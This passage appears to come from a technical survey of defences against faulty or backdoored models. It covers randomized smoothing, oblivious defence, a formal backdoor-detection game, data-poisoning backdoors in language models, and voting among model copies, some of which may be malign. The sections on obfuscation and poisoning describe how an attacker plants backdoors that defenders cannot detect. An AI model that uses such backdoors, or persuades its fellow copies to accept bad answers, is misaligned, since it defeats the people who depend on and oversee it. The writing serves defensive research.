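|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 (67) | 57 | 71.1 (82.8) |
| 1.0 | 37 (57) | 44.6 | 54.3 (77.1) |
| 2.0 | 19 (44) | 30.4 | 29.5 (60.0) |
| 3.0 | 12 (44) | 23.4 | 13.1 (60.0) |

The diffusion model helps a lot at small radii and not at all at large ones. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, attribute part of the lost accuracy to the diffusion model's errors in estimating the noise, which leave images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They search for the noise that most increases the classifier's loss and train on the results, so they are using adversarial training within a smoothing method. They report the best certified accuracy so far on ImageNet.

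These radii are small for large pictures. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 allows an opponent to change a thousand pixels by about 8/255 each. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing every one by 4/255, as the usual test of adversarially trained models allows, moves the picture by

$$\tfrac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1.$$

This is twice the largest radius in the table.

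A different kind of noise would not help much. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered opponents who can change every value by up to $\varepsilon$. Any noise distribution that protects all classifiers against them must have a standard deviation that grows, in nearly every value, at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values. Ignoring constants, that is again 6.1 here, six times the range from black to white. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also shows that Gaussian noise already has essentially the best possible dependence on $d$.

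The position is better for changes measured by Euclidean distance. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger picture stays recognisable under stronger noise, so $\sigma$ and the certified radius can grow with the resolution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) found plenty of theory about the problem of high dimension but little work on solving it. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) is a later attempt, which splits the picture into two smaller ones and smooths each separately.

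### Removing a fault without finding it

Smoothing does not protect against a builder who wants the model to fail on a particular input. The builder can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of that input, which hardly affects average accuracy, and the vote then returns the wrong answer.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from an outside company. The company has hidden a backdoor in the detector, a fault that a secret trigger sets off. For example, a fraudulent return might pass if the address reads "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Cryptography can make such a backdoor impossible to detect efficiently, but the paper shows that the buyer can sometimes remove it without detecting it.

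The method of Goldwasser and colleagues is a form of self-correction, so it needs structure in the true labels. Suppose the labels are close to a linear function of $n$ numbers, and inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. The corrector for modular arithmetic fails here because $x - r$ may fall outside the region or land where the attacker has planted errors. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two points on a line with $x$, so that each point by itself is uniformly random. They query the model at both points, extrapolate linearly from its outputs to $x$, repeat this several times and take the median.

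Extending the line magnifies errors. If the two points lie at distances 0.9 and 1.0 from $x$ and the model returns $a$ and $b$, the estimate at $x$ is $10a - 9b$, so errors of 0.01 in $a$ and $b$ can become an error of 0.19. In general the magnification grows in proportion to $n$, because random points in many dimensions tend to lie far from $x$. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, an improved version reduces the growth to $n^{0.9}$ and prevents the attacker from biasing the average answer. The basic method needs no labelled data, and its number of queries does not depend on $n$, whereas fitting a new linear model would take a number of examples proportional to $n$.

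A similar method works for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. The buyer uses the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then re-estimates their weights from clean data. The attacker cannot hide an important combination without making the model visibly less accurate.

The repaired model may still make mistakes, but essentially the same ones as a model the attacker never touched. The buyer can check the suspect model's average accuracy with a modest random sample, but generally has to assume that the true labels have the required structure, which nobody has shown for tax fraud.

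### Relearning the model

A defender who knows no equation for the correct answers can try to relearn the function from the suspect model's own behaviour. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function $f$ from a known class.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from that distribution.
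3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from the same class that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to tell which.

The trigger $x^*$ has to be random. If the attacker could choose it before choosing $f$, they could start from a function with an unusual value at $x^*$ and change that value to a normal one, and the defender could not tell the original function from the altered one.

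The defender uses the suspect function to label about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs. The chance that $f$ and $f^*$ differ on at least one of them is at most about one in five. The defender learns a new function from this sample, uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats the process with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function, the defender rejects the input.

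With enough repetitions, the defender fails with probability at most about $15v\varepsilon$, where $v$ is the VC dimension of the class. For $v = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, each round takes 2 million examples, and the defender fails at most about 0.15% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is as large as $1/v$, the defence can break down. The class can label some set of $v$ inputs in every possible way, so if the attacker changes one of those labels, the defender can't detect the change from the others.

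A network with 7 billion parameters has a VC dimension at least on the order of 7 billion, so for a failure probability of 1%, the bound requires about 2 trillion examples in each of several hundred rounds. The defender must also be able to learn the class in a reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class with a polynomial-time learner also has a polynomial-time defence.

Defence can be much easier than learning. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no tests to a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose $f$ is a tree with 1,000 leaves on uniformly random bits, and $f^*$ may differ from it on at most one input in $2^{40}$. A leaf at depth $k$ receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of inputs. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $k_1$ in $f$ and $k_2$ in $f^*$, the two trees disagree on at least a fraction $2^{-(k_1+k_2)}$ of inputs, so $k_1 + k_2$ is at least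 40. But a random input reaches depth 20 in $f$ with probability at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%, so the trigger almost always goes deeper than 20 in $f^*$. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches depth 20, which takes one run of the tree and no learning.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general programs of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. The attacker scrambles the code of a keyed function that looks random. To plant the backdoor, the attacker modifies the key so that it reveals nothing about the output at $x^*$, writes the opposite output for $x^*$ into the program, and scrambles the result. No efficient defender can then distinguish $f$ paired with a random input from $f^*$ paired with its trigger.

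Some common attacks cannot exploit this. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data that teach the model to misbehave when an input satisfies a secret rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) observes that the model must learn the rule from labelled examples during training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover an installed rule by repeating the training run.

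Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defence both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule a cryptographically hard problem. Attackers can avoid the result by writing the weights directly or controlling the randomness used in training. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which are impossible to get if the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048 and nobody knows them. The game with a random trigger doesn't cover that case either, because the factors are not a random draw from ordinary prompts.

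### Combining several copies

Without any such structure, an engineer can still run several copies of a model on the same input and combine their answers. Paul Christiano proposed a version of this in 2016, called reliability amplification. He hoped to build capable systems from many decisions by weaker ones, but errors accumulate. If a system relies on ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of being malign, it fails almost 10% of the time.

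In his scheme, three copies discuss a problem, each proposes an action, and all three vote on the proposals. If each copy is malign with an independent probability of 1%, two or more are malign only about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is malign about 3% of the time, and the outcome then depends on whether the other two can recognise a bad proposal. If they choose at random among the three proposals, the overall risk is still about 1%.

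Voting works in ordinary fault-tolerant computers because all the sound copies give the same answer, but Christiano's copies may each have a different good answer. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies cannot tell them apart, no vote can bring the chance of choosing the bad one below 1%. A malign copy that is much more capable than the others could also persuade them to accept a bad answer. In a long task, the copies would have to share one plan so that the others could continue if one failed.

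The scheme also assumes that failures are random rather than caused by the input. A reader objected that voting makes errors more likely on inputs where the model usually fails. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time on some question, a majority of 15 is wrong 79% of the time. If a trigger always makes the model fail, every copy fails. The linear corrector avoids this because each attempt uses different random inputs, so a fault at $x$ cannot affect all the votes.

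Copies of one model have especially similar weaknesses. *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* studies a theoretical model of voting designed for programs that play Go. It proves that a diverse team approaches perfect play as it grows, while a team of copies of one program keeps making a significant number of mistakes. But diverse systems can also fail together. If each member of a team errs on 1% of inputs, and a tenth of those errors have a cause that affects every member, the team errs on at least 0.1% of inputs, however many members it has.

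*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often separately written programs fail on the same input. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program. AI agents wrote the new programs, using different models and three programming languages. On 429 of a million random inputs, at least two of the 48 accepted programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

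Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. If the programs had failed independently, groups would have averaged less than one failure, so shared mistakes accounted for nearly all the failures that remained.

### Which real tasks have the needed structure

Self-correction works best for exact computation. If a chip sometimes multiplies matrices wrongly, software can split each matrix into two random parts, have the chip compute the four products and add the results. This would protect calculations over a finite field against faults in the hardware or the code. It would not fix a model's bad judgement, because a model can make bad decisions even when every multiplication is correct.

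Numerical predictions may be a middle case. If the true relationship is close to a polynomial of degree $k$ in $n$ variables, the method of Goldwasser and colleagues still works, but it can magnify errors by a factor of order $(nk^2)^k$. For a quadratic in 10 variables, that factor is about 1,600, ignoring constants. The corrected answer would therefore be useful only if the model were extremely accurate on most inputs.

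For questions in ordinary language, an engineer might ask a chatbot the same thing in 15 random wordings and take the most common answer. This can remove errors that depend on the wording. But all the wordings are close to the original question, so if the model is wrong about the subject, or has been trained to answer falsely about it, the vote will probably return the same wrong answer. The engineer would have to derive the answer from the replies to unrelated random questions to correct the model as the linear corrector does. Nobody knows how to do this for a medical diagnosis, or for deciding whether an agent's next action is safe.
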